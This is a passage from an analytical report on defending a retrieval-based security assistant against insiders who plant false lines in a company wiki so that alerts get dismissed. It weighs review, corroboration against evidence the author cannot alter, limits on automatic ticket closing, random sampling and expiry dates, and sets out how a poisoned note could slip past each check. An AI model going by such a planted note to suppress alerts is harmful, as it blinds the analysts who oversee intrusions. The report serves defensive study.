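or 8 hours and 20 minutes. That is more than one person's full-time job, and bored reviewers would probably approve most edits after a glance. If only 5 percent of edits suppress alerts or change access, Tarn would review an average of 2.5 a day, which takes 25 minutes.

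Tarn could use some of the saved time for better reviews. At an hour each, the 2.5 sensitive edits would still take less than a third of the time needed to skim everything. An hour is enough to look up the schedule, check recent alerts and ask someone outside the backup team.

The saving depends on picking out the right 5 percent. Software that searches for words such as "ignore" or "close" would miss a sentence that describes the activity as normal, though that sentence could have the same effect. It would be safer to select edits by page, so that every edit to an alert's response steps is reviewed, even if it looks trivial. This would raise the number of reviews somewhat.

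Review also delays honest corrections, which is the main argument for broad write access. Tarn could publish ordinary edits at once and hold only sensitive ones for review. In an emergency, an engineer could make a temporary exception that expires after a day unless someone else approves it.

### Corroboration against live data

*Corroboration* means checking a note's claim against evidence that its author could not have written or changed. The claim that night-time alerts are "expected" is too vague to check, so Tarn first has to break it into questions about the particular night.

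| Question | Where to look | Who controls the evidence at Tarn |
|---|---|---|
| Was a backup job running? | The backup scheduler | The backup engineer |
| Which program read the files? | Monitoring software on the servers | The SOC |
| Where did the data go? | Network traffic records | The network team |
| Did the copies arrive? | The storage system's log | The backup engineer |

Suppose the backup job runs from one to two, and an alert fires at ten past three. The scheduler shows no job at that time, so the assistant should pass the alert to an analyst whatever the runbook contains. An alert at half past one needs more checking, because an intruder could be using the account while the real backup runs. The monitoring software might show that an unfamiliar program read the files, or network records might show data going to an unknown address.

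Some checks are less decisive than they seem. Backup programs usually compress data, so the storage system may receive much less than the account read. Tarn would need to know how large this gap normally is before treating it as suspicious.

The most serious problem arises when the author of the note also controls the evidence. The backup engineer, or an intruder using the engineer's account, could add a false job to the scheduler to match the false line. An assistant that checked only the scheduler and the storage log would find that both agreed with the note, and the analyst would become more confident. The CERT insider who blamed his supervisor produced the same effect by planting the logic bomb in the location given in his forged log entry.

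At least one piece of evidence should therefore come from a system the author can't change. At Tarn, the SOC's monitoring software and the network records both qualify if the engineer has no administrator rights over them. In a small company, one administrator may control all four sources. The company could then send copies of its logs to an outside service that won't let anyone delete them before a fixed date. That would stop an insider from shortening the retention period, as Nickolas Sharp did at Ubiquiti, but it wouldn't correct a record that was already false when the service received it.

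Pathak and Sharma recommend corroboration across diverse sources as one defense but did not test it. No experiment described so far has measured how well an assistant corroborates notes when an insider controls some of the evidence.

### Limits on what a note may cause

Tarn could also let the assistant use a note to explain an alert but not to close it. The assistant could show the runbook line and report that the activity may be a backup. The ticket would stay open until the live data supported that explanation or an analyst investigated and decided.

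The ticket system should enforce this limit, not the model's instructions. If the assistant's account has no permission to close tickets, no text the assistant retrieves can change that. A separate, simple program could close an alert when an approved exception covers it and independent evidence confirms a backup. This program would never read the wiki, so a persuasive sentence there could not affect it.

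The limit doesn't stop a note from persuading people. Microsoft tells users of its assistants to apply human judgment, but an analyst who has just read a convincing explanation may close the ticket without looking further. It might help if the assistant showed the live evidence before the runbook's explanation, but this would need testing with real analysts.

Having people decide every case also takes a lot of time. In the earlier example, Tarn's analysts correctly closed 7,500 harmless alerts. At five minutes each, that would take 625 hours, so most companies would want software to close the well-supported cases.

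Tarn could then investigate a random sample of the closed alerts. If it picks one in 20, the chance that it examines at least one of an intruder's alerts over $n$ nights, with one alert a night, is

$$1-0.95^n$$

The chance that the alert has been selected for investigation at least once is 5 percent after one night, about 51 percent after 14 and about 79 percent after 30. Investigators still have to recognize the intrusion. But the sampling rate stays the same however quiet the alert seems and however much people trust the page, which counters the trust trap. Someone outside the backup team should run the selection.

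### Expiry dates and visible authorship

An exception with an expiry date stops working unless somebody renews it. Without an expiry date, it can last for years, as most of SigmaHQ's exclusions do. If Tarn's exceptions lapse after 90 days, a planted one can do damage for at most that long before somebody looks at it again. Expiry would not stop an intruder who needs the exception for only one night.

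Each renewal should require new evidence and approval from someone other than the author. If Tarn has 200 exceptions, that means about 800 renewals a year, or roughly three per working day. At ten minutes each, they add about half an hour of review a day. If people renew exceptions without checking them, the company spends that time and gets very little protection.

When an exception lapses, the alert should return to the analysts' queue. The assistant could still show the old explanation, marked as expired. If an honest engineer accidentally lets an exception lapse, the result is some extra work but no gap in monitoring.

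The assistant's answer should also show who wrote the relevant line, when that line last changed, who approved it, and whether live data supports it. The page's date isn't enough, because someone may have corrected a spelling mistake yesterday on a page whose instructions are three years old. A link to the original text would let the analyst check whether the assistant summarized it correctly.

Microsoft's general office assistant already showed some of this in the 2024 tests. The main weakness of showing authorship is that a senior engineer's name may reassure readers for the same poor reasons that it raises a reputation score. Putting the evidence and date before the name might reduce this.

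Because the wiki records who made each edit, it could also easily message engineers whenever an edit under their name suppresses an alert. An engineer who had not made the edit could report it the same day, while the sign-in logs still existed. An intruder who also controlled the engineer's email could delete the message, so Tarn should send a copy to a colleague.

### The backup line under each check

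The table shows each check applied to the Tarn line, assuming somebody planted it. The costs are rough, and "none known" in the last column means no work described here tested the check against insiders who write false operational notes.

| Check | What it could catch | What it would miss | Main cost | Test against insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingestion filter | Hidden instructions added to the page | A plain false sentence | False alarms about niche pages | None known |
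| RobustRAG | The false page, if most other passages are correct | The false page once enough tickets repeat it | A separate model answer for each group | None known |
| Signature | Changes made outside the wiki, and perhaps a stolen session | The engineer's own false edit | Managing keys | None known |
| RAGOrigin | The page and its copies, after a report | Intent, and any answer that nobody reports | About two seconds per report on the researchers' machines | One simulated administrator who deleted correct texts |
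| Structured form | An exception for the whole night | A false exception for the right hour | Building the form, and less freedom for staff | None known |
| Second reviewer | A claim that the reviewer actually checks | A plausible claim, or an accomplice's approval | 25 minutes a day for sensitive edits | None known for notes |
| Corroboration | Activity that doesn't match a real backup | A false story supported by records the author controls | Connecting the assistant to other systems | None known |
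| Limit on closing | Automatic closure because of the note alone | An analyst whom the note persuades | More alerts for people to handle | None known |
| Expiry date | A false exception that has lasted for months | Damage done before it lapses | Half an hour a day for 200 exceptions | None known |
| Visible authorship | An old line, or an edit the named author denies | A recent false line from a respected engineer | Changes to the index and the display | None known |

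These checks add less to one another when the same people control them. A dishonest engineer who can add false jobs to the scheduler, and who has an accomplice to approve the exception, could make the form, the second signature and the scheduler all support the false line. The two would still have no control over the SOC's own monitoring or the random sample. If Tarn can set up only a few of these checks at first, it should include at least one that the backup team cannot influence.
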